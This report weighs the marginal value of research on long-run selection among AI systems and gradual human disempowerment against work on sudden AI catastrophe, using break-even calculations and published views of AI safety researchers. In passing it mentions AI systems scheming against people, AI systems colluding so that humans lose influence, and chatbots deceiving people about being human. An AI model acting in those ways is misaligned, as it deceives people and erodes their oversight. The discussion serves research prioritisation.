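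This is a good answer for values that can wait. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, Joe Carlsmith looked for cases where it fails. He asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" systems whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, leaving aside whether human workers can compete. He argued that even if people have solved the technical problem of alignment, some good things, such as consciousness, beauty or the prevention of suffering, might be inherently uncompetitive. People would then have to trade off goodness, control and success in competition. Preventing suffering is the clearest example, since a civilisation can't postpone it without letting the suffering happen.

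The assumption best supports a low marginal value for selection research if it will come true without extra effort. Wei Dai thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something researchers would have to make true, and paulfchristiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name. But much of that effort would go into making aligned systems as capable as unaligned ones, which alignment researchers and AI companies already have reasons to do. So even if the assumption is far from guaranteed, a separate field of selection research might have little to add.

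### Remedies that make things worse

A world order strong enough to restrain competition could become the lasting tyranny that Bostrom and Assadi warn about. MacAskill's model gives an idea of how much of that risk would be worth taking.

Suppose that a world authority would stop selection completely, but has a probability $t$ of turning into a tyranny that destroys all the future's value. On the figures of 80 and 10 per cent, the future is worth 8 points without the authority and 15.2 with a benign one. The authority breaks even when

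$$(1-t)\times 15.2=8$$

which gives a $t$ of 47 per cent. If survivors would achieve 60 per cent of what is feasible anyway, the future is worth 48 points without the authority and 51.2 with it, and the greatest acceptable risk falls to 6 per cent. If later actors would also repair 90 per cent of the damage from selection by gentler means, it falls to 0.6 per cent. A tyranny that caused great suffering would be worse than an empty future, which lowers all three figures.

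Therefore only someone pessimistic about the default future could justify a dangerous remedy. But few people who work on selection propose one, and much of the research consists of measurements and simulations that give nobody new power.

MacAskill lists reducing the concentration of power among the most promising ways to improve $F$, but some limits on competition would concentrate power. An analyst who puts both projects under "flourishing" and adds up their benefits could miss that one partly undoes the other. Tractability can also be negative, if doubling a field's size produces more bad policies than good ones.

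### Drift as progress

Some people doubt that preventing value drift would be good. Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI risk treat AI systems as alien and seek too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. Earlier generations would have disliked many present-day values, and it isn't obvious that those generations should have been able to prevent these values.

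Beren (2026) gave another reason for doubt in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He argued that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through specific mechanisms, above all Malthusian competition, in which populations press against the limits of their resources. If competition produced love and curiosity once, it might again produce something people would recognise as valuable.

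Bostrom calls the belief that evolution will keep leading in desirable directions the Panglossian view. He objects that past progress may have been luck and that, even if it wasn't, it may not continue. He adds that the evolutionary record is biased evidence, because only beings whose own evolution produced intelligence can look back on it. They would see a history of success even if such success were extremely rare.

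Human affection also developed under different conditions, among animals that raised helpless children and depended on their neighbours. AI systems don't have to raise young, because their owners can copy them in seconds, and nobody has shown that they would face the same pressures. Beren's argument is a reason not to assume that competition destroys everything of value, but it isn't enough to predict which values would survive among AI systems.

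One can accept some drift without accepting all of it. MacAskill rejects any fixed picture of the ideal future and aims for what he calls viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes. People in such a society could change their values after reflection and argument, whereas selection could change values even if everyone who reflected on the change would have objected. MacAskill says this approach doesn't require objective moral facts, since a person who rejects them can ask what they would want after an ideal process of reflection.

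Uncertainty about whether drift is harmful makes stopping it less valuable but studying it more valuable. Suppose that selection is equally likely to subtract 7.2 points or add 7.2. Stopping it without knowing which would gain nothing on average. Finding out first, and stopping it only if it is harmful, would gain 3.6 points on average.

### A break-even calculation

These arguments change different inputs, so the way to see their combined effect is to put the inputs into one calculation. With logarithmic returns, and for a small addition to either field,

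$$\frac{\text{value of one more person on selection}}{\text{value of one more person on catastrophes}}\approx\frac{L_s}{L_c}\times\frac{N_c}{N_s}\times\frac{d_s}{d_c}$$

Here $L$ is the points lost to each problem, $N$ is the number of FTEs already working on it, and $d$ is the share of the problem that doubling the field would solve. The subscripts $s$ and $c$ mean selection and catastrophe. All the inputs below are invented, though the headcounts resemble the earlier estimates.

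The favourable case uses MacAskill's 80 and 10 per cent. Catastrophe costs 2 points and has 1,000 FTEs. Selection causes a tenth of the loss from poor quality, or 7.2 points, and has 50. Before tractability, the comparison is

$$\frac{7.2}{2}\times\frac{1{,}000}{50}=3.6\times 20=72$$

If the two problems are equally tractable, one more person working on selection does 72 times as much good as one more person working to prevent catastrophe. The two would do equal good if doubling the selection field solved 1/72 as large a share of its problem as doubling the catastrophe field. For example, if doubling the catastrophe field would solve 10 per cent of its problem, doubling the selection field would need to solve 0.14 per cent of its own.

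In the unfavourable case, the chance of survival is still 80 per cent, but survivors obtain 60 per cent of achievable value. Catastrophe now costs 20 per cent of 60, or 12 points. Poor quality costs 80 per cent of 40, or 32 points, and a tenth of that is 3.2. Later actors fix 90 per cent of the damage from selection, leaving 0.32 points for present work to influence. An analyst who draws the boundary of the field more widely also counts 200 people instead of 50. The comparison becomes

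$$\frac{0.32}{12}\times\frac{1{,}000}{200}=0.0267\times 5=0.133$$

Selection would have to be 7.5 times as tractable as catastrophe to break even. A doubling of the field would need to solve 75 per cent of the problem, which is hardly credible. (If the later repairs count towards what survivors obtain, catastrophe costs 12.7 points instead of 12, and the required multiple is about 8.)

The favourable and unfavourable cases differ by a factor of 540. Better surviving futures account for a factor of 13.5, because they multiply the loss from catastrophe by 6 and divide the loss from selection by 2.25. Later actors account for a factor of 10, and the larger headcount for a factor of 4. The next table shows the effects of these changes separately and together. Its last column also applies the invented discount from earlier, a factor of 1/25, for findings that governments rarely adopt.

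| Change from the favourable case | Advantage of selection work at equal tractability | Advantage at one twenty-fifth of the tractability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 2.9 |
| 200 FTEs instead of 50 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Later actors fix 90% | 7.2 | 0.29 |
| Survivors obtain 60% | 5.3 | 0.21 |
| Later actors fix 90%, with 200 FTEs | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Survivors obtain 60%, with 200 FTEs | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Survivors obtain 60%, and later actors fix 90% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
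| All three | 0.13 | 0.005 |

If selection work is as tractable as catastrophe work, no single change reverses the ranking. Catastrophe work comes out ahead only with both a good default future and capable successors, but with both, it does so even if the headcount stays at 50. If selection work is a twenty-fifth as tractable, any one of the changes puts catastrophe work ahead. In the case favourable to selection, the two break even when selection work is 1/72 as tractable, which is within the range that MacAskill and Trammell give for flourishing work (10 to 100 times less tractable than survival work). So even someone who accepts the favourable figures for everything else needs a view on tractability to rank selection first.

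The chance of survival matters less over the range that most analysts would consider. Lowering it from 80 to 50 per cent in the favourable case raises the loss from catastrophe to 5 points and cuts the loss from selection to 4.5, which reduces selection work's advantage from 72 to 18. Every figure in the table is proportional to selection's share of the poor quality, so if that share is a hundredth instead of a tenth, they all fall by a factor of ten.

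If the two cases are equally plausible, catastrophe causes an average loss of 7 points and selection causes an average loss of 3.76 after later repairs. At equal tractability, selection work then has an advantage of about 11 to 1 with 50 people in the field, or 2.7 to 1 with 200. The favourable case dominates the average because selection work has so much more to gain in it, so the result is not midway between the two cases. Even if the favourable case had only a one in ten chance, the two kinds of work would be close, at 1.8 to 1 with 50 people. If selection work is a twenty-fifth as tractable, the 11 to 1 advantage at even odds becomes a disadvantage of more than 2 to 1.

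## What analysts and surveys conclude

A few analysts have published estimates of scale, tractability and future attention, which a break-even calculation requires. Most of them assess related topics (research on interacting agents, methods for governing many AI systems at once, and gradual disempowerment), and hardly any assess work on long-run selection by name.

### Critch's scores for research fields

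Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gives the most detailed scores in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He gave ten fields marks out of ten for how much a contribution would help prevent AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He also scored how much a researcher would learn in each field, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective", but he arrived at them over two years of work on a longer research agenda, and he gives his reasons.

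One reader replied with alternative scores, which they admitted to making up on the spot. The table shows six of the ten fields. A higher neglect score means a more neglected field.

| Field | Helpfulness, Critch | Helpfulness, reader | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030, Critch | Neglect in 2022, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent learning (training AI agents together) | 2 | 1 | 5, 4, 0 | 2 |
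| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 3 | 7, 5, 4 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 6 | 8, 7, 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 9 | 8, 6, 2 | 3 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 8 | 5, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and decisions) | 3 | 5 | 9, 8, 7 | 9 |

Across all ten fields, the two sets of helpfulness scores have a correlation of only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The correlation between Critch's neglect scores for 2020 and the reader's for 2022 is 0.71. These figures are rough because they come from ten fields and two scorers, but the pattern is plausible, since it's much easier to agree on which fields are small than on which ones help.

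Critch gave multi-agent learning a 2 out of 10, although he thought most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complex behaviour of multi-agent systems. He marked the field down because he expected companies to use its results to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger people. He most liked projects that teach separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since that could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But machines that cooperate very well with each other could also leave people out, and people might gradually lose their influence. He still gave the field 6 out of 10 for education, because its researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make a group of agents behave.

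His rating of 2 therefore reflects his judgment of how a typical paper in the field affects the world, including any harm it does. It is not evidence that interactions among AI systems don't matter.

Critch gave computational social choice a 7 because he expected companies to widely sell AI systems that serve individual customers well. Society would then change too fast for people to monitor, and algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. He considered social choice the most mature field for working out the rules for this. He called leaving that work to future AI systems a terrible idea, because people who hadn't done it themselves couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable.

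On accountability, Critch compares AI laboratories to drug companies. A company that wants to make synthetic viruses must be certified, follow standard safety protocols and accept outside audits. In 2020, an AI laboratory could build something more dangerous in private and set its own rules. Critch hoped that researchers who worked on accountable products would come to want accountable companies too.

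Both scores rest on Critch's theory of how technical work influences politics. Governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can say that nobody could comply with a rule if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but this is harder to claim if they are one year away or already exist. A researcher who publishes a working method early therefore makes a rule more likely. If Critch is right, researchers have some influence over the chance that governments adopt a rule against harmful selection, for which this report earlier used an invented figure of 2 per cent.

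Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, replied that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. Regulators may go easy on established firms and hard on new competitors, for example. Critch mostly defended starting, because once governments have begun to regulate how companies use data, they can improve the rules later. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it is weaker in a market where a badly aimed rule can favour the wrong agents for years before anyone corrects it.

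### What Christiano and Shah disputed

In his comments on Critch's essay, Paul Christiano doubted that so much would be left to do once each AI system reliably did what its user wanted. He pointed out that people could still form firms and governments, which would use AI, and that AI systems could represent people in markets and democracies. He asked which remaining risks technical research could reduce.

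Christiano ranked improving institutions among the best things anyone can do for the world, but he thought that most of this work wouldn't look like AI research and that computer scientists weren't the best people to do it. His argument is a reason to place less value on adding another machine learning researcher to this area, but not on adding another lawyer or economist.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society more stable and may hasten a destructive outcome. In his view, AI systems have to fit into society as well as serve their users, which means being transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, said the approach deserved some attention simply because it was neglected.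 Christiano replied that he was trying to understand why Critch thought it was so much more important even before accounting for neglectedness.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*, also thought the main disagreement was about the relative size of the risks. He had previously estimated a 10 per cent risk of existentially bad alignment failures if nobody motivated by the long-run future intervened. The estimate was fairly low because he thought companies had strong incentives to get alignment right. He suggested that Critch might agree about those incentives. If so, they would differ mainly over whether ordinary governance could handle the remaining problems, and Shah was much more optimistic that it could.

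Shah also objected to the score of 1 for preference learning. A government might demand that chatbots almost never trick people into thinking they are human. To comply, a company has to turn that demand into a training signal, and Shah considered research on how to do so one of the best ways to satisfy the public demands Critch cared about. By that argument, some ordinary alignment research would also help enforce rules against undesirable agents.

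None of the three measured anything, and they wrote before companies deployed language models on a large scale. In their exchange, they agreed that multi-agent problems exist but disagreed about how much harm would remain after companies and governments responded in the usual ways.

### Critch's forecast and the field in 2026

Critch predicted that by 2030 nobody could call multi-agent learning neglected. His forecast covered the whole field, including commercial work, so it can be right even though only about 40 people work on multi-agent safety and gradual disempowerment. Companies now run large groups of interacting agents, as he expected. The forecast looks broadly right four years early, although much of the growth came from language models given a shared task, and he was rating work on agents trained together by reinforcement learning.

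He also doubted that the field would become more civic-minded unless arguments like his changed people's thinking. The multi-agent safety call and ARIA's programme are signs of some change, which may have come from such arguments or from trouble caused by deployed agents.

Two of his other forecasts also fit the counts so far. He expected interpretability to become crowded, and it now accounts for about a fifth of the technical FTEs in McAleese's table. He expected agent foundations to stay neglected, and most of the theoretical agendas in Arb Research's review still have ten people or fewer. However, misreading his 0 for multi-agent learning as a score for multi-agent safety would suggest that a field of about 40 people has no room for newcomers.

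### How 80,000 Hours ranks gradual disempowerment

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours listed gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities" in its site menu, along with space governance, the moral status of digital minds and catastrophic misuse of AI. A separate list of "core problems" included power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics.

This is a lower placing, but the two lists don't rank problems by the marginal value of working on them. The core problems include climate change and global health, which already receive vastly more money than any AI risk. They also include extreme power concentration, though 80,000 Hours estimates that only tens of people work on preventing it. A problem's placing may depend as much on how well 80,000 Hours understands it as on how much good one more person would do.

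80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory" and gives no headcount, so the profile doesn't use the organisation's own scoring method. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and it gives four reasons for doubt. Advanced AI may help solve the problem anyway, or there may be no good solution. AI systems that aren't scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, even if they cause some loss of control. And a future in which people have gradually lost power might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

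It still concludes that more people should study the problem and that some should probably focus on it. It recommends doing research first and policy work later, once the threats and remedies are clearer, and suggests that people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science may be especially useful. The reading list includes Assadi's essay and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, so whoever compiled it saw selection as part of the same subject.

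80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Its ranking may still be right, but an analyst who treats the ranking and Coefficient's grants as independent judgements is probably counting some of the same reasoning twice.

### The exchange at Forethought

When MacAskill's organisation, Forethought, announced itself on the EA Forum in March 2025, a reader asked whether it would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A member of the team said yes, but was personally less convinced of the value of this work than some colleagues were. The team member gave three reasons:

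- People would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI.
- The more likely scenarios might be merely "alien", and not particularly bad.
- It seemed especially hard to steer history away from whatever bad outcomes remained.

David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replied that many people don't see the problem coming, including many in AI safety, who tend to be too optimistic that companies will put safety before competitiveness. He added that seeing it wouldn't be enough, because the bad outcome results from a social dilemma, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. He accused the team member of assuming that other people will deal with any real problem. He summarised the opposing view as "won't be neglected" and "is not tractable", and his own as "currently neglected, could require a lot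 of work to become tractable", but important enough to justify the effort.

The team member's first and last reasons seem to conflict, since people who can stop a bad scenario can evidently steer history. The reasons are compatible if the scenarios vary in difficulty, because others would then deal with the manageable ones and leave early researchers with those that nobody can do much about. This argument is stronger than the one Krueger attacked, but it assumes that every problem is either easy enough for latecomers to solve or hopeless for everyone. An early researcher could still matter in intermediate cases, such as a treaty that governments would sign if somebody had already developed a way to verify it.

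If, as Krueger holds, a lot of work must come before any progress, returns start low and rise later. That is a reason to build a field, but it undermines the calculation in which the sixth researcher solves a fortieth of the problem. A donor who agrees with Krueger should expect to fund many years of work before judging the results.

The team member thought the strongest practical implication might be a case for having one multilateral project develop human-level AI, instead of several competing companies and countries, but was very unsure of this. This was a personal opinion, and the team member believed that two colleagues, Fin and Tom, were quite worried about gradual disempowerment. People in the same small organisation reached different conclusions after reading the same paper and attending a seminar with one of its authors.

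### Surveys of researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of researchers who already worked on AI safety and governance. The survey was sent to 135 people, including some independent researchers and people at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. None of the organisations named in the paper is an AI company.

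Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included war, deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. As a group, respondents rated the scenarios about equally likely, but individuals disagreed strongly. The group result could look much the same whether respondents each favoured a different scenario or had no idea which was most likely.

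The survey is now six years old, and its authors advised readers to treat the results as signposts. It is evidence against the claim that experts had dismissed everything except a sudden takeover. But it didn't ask about long-run selection separately, and it asked which catastrophe was likely, not where one more person would help most. A researcher who thought takeover and gradual loss of influence were equally probable might still send every newcomer to work on takeover if nobody could do anything about the gradual loss.

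Survey results also depend on who is asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, against about 7 per cent among technical researchers. It adds that people who consider the subject silly may not reply. Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI risk professionally, so their results can't represent the views of AI researchers in general, or of economists and evolutionary biologists, who may know more about selection.

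### Votes and audiences

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate on whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to increase the value of the futures in which we survive. Users could place their avatar anywhere on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). The voters were self-selected users of one website, so their positions would be poor evidence of what analysts in general think, whatever the result.

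The wording also splits work to prevent acute catastrophes between the two sides. The organisers told people who valued preventing an AI takeover mainly for avoiding extinction to vote "agree", and those who valued it mainly for other reasons, such as keeping the future under democratic human control, to vote "disagree". One participant guessed that a takeover had perhaps a one in three chance of killing nearly everyone. On that guess, if all takeovers are equally bad, two thirds of the benefit from preventing them would count as improving futures in which humanity survives. In *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, another voter put almost all existential risk from AI in that category and thought it deserved the most attention. Someone who wanted every spare researcher to work on takeover could therefore have voted the same way as someone who wanted them to work on selection.

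The comments are more useful than the positions on the scale. According to a contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, people kept coming back to what anyone could do to improve the future. David Manheim's post for the event, "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?", drew 23 comments (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). The voter who counted most AI risk as a matter of surviving futures also doubted that the question was very useful for deciding what to do, since a lot of work affects both aims. Another participant thought the two options were less distinct than they look.

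A more recent survey, from March 2026, also doesn't address long-run selection directly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave 89 people the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident people were, and how high a global priority the risk should be. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. More importantly for this subject, the question about likelihood combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't distinguish a sudden catastrophe from a slow loss of control.

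The EA Forum's debate that month asked whether a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, go well for other sentient beings (Tremlett, 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*). The answer matters for how good the future would be if humanity survives, but voters didn't have to say what the next researcher should work on. No 2026 survey seems to ask AI safety researchers or grantmakers to compare selection with acute catastrophes.

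### Where the disagreement comes from

These judgements differ for four reasons, which match the four doubts in 80,000 Hours' profile.

| Source of disagreement | Reason to value the work less | Reason to value it more |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Shah expects ordinary governance to handle most of what alignment leaves over | Critch thinks interactions among many systems cause most of the risk |
| Tractability | The Forethought team member sees little chance of steering history | Krueger thinks enough work could make the problem tractable |
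| Future attention | People may foresee the problem and have AI to help them | Krueger replies that a social dilemma persists even when everyone sees it |
| Values | The outcome may be alien but not bad | 80,000 Hours warns that unconscious AI systems could replace people, at the cost of most of the future's value |

The critics have the most support on tractability, because even the problem's advocates concede much of their case. Kulveit and his co-authors emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Krueger, one of those co-authors, says only that the problem might become tractable.

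Future attention is the easiest of the four to test. The optimists gain support if governments and companies respond to early signs of harmful competition without outside prompting, and Krueger gains support if everyone sees the signs but nobody wants to act first. More evidence won't settle the disagreement about values in the same way, because two people could agree on exactly what a competitive future would contain and still disagree about whether it was a loss.

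### Do many analysts think the work has little value?

The explicit judgements don't show that many analysts assign a low marginal value to work on selection. Assadi doubts its tractability, and the Forethought team member was less convinced of the value of working on a neighbouring problem. Shah and Christiano disputed Critch's priorities, but Christiano considered better institutions extremely important. Critch and Krueger take the other side. 80,000 Hours wants more research and thinks the right person might do even more good on an emerging priority than on a core one. MacAskill has argued that effective altruism would do more good if it spread people and money more widely across a list of causes that includes gradual disempowerment. Each side consists of a handful of people, nearly all from the same intellectual community, and most were discussing something broader than selection.

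Most of the case that people generally have a low opinion of this work is therefore an inference from where they work and donate. Those choices are some evidence, since a researcher who spends a career on AI takeover has presumably considered alternatives. But the money mostly reflects one organisation's decisions, as Coefficient Giving made nearly three quarters of the 2025 grants in Manifund's table. Researchers' choices also depend on which jobs are available, and hardly anyone advertises jobs in long-run selection.

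Analysts can consider a problem important even when few people work on it, as with power concentration. 80,000 Hours ranks it as a core problem, and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving hoped to see ten times as many people working usefully on it by 2027, while expecting the first 50 to have a hard time. The headcount was low because people had not been thinking seriously about the problem for very long.

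Even supporters may not want a field to grow as fast as possible. One researcher who works on gradual disempowerment replied to MacAskill that a large influx of people with a utilitarian outlook could distort the discussion in young fields, even if each of them was reasonable. On that view, the value of one more person depends on who the person is, which headcounts and average scores don't measure.

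A direct, inexpensive test would be to ask a random sample of AI safety researchers and grantmakers, along with some economists and evolutionary biologists, where they would place the next ten researchers and the next $2 million. The questionnaire would have to distinguish selection from takeover and gradual disempowerment. It would also need separate questions on scale, tractability and expected future attention, because a respondent who thinks the problem is huge but hopeless and one who thinks it is small but easy might both assign no researchers to it.
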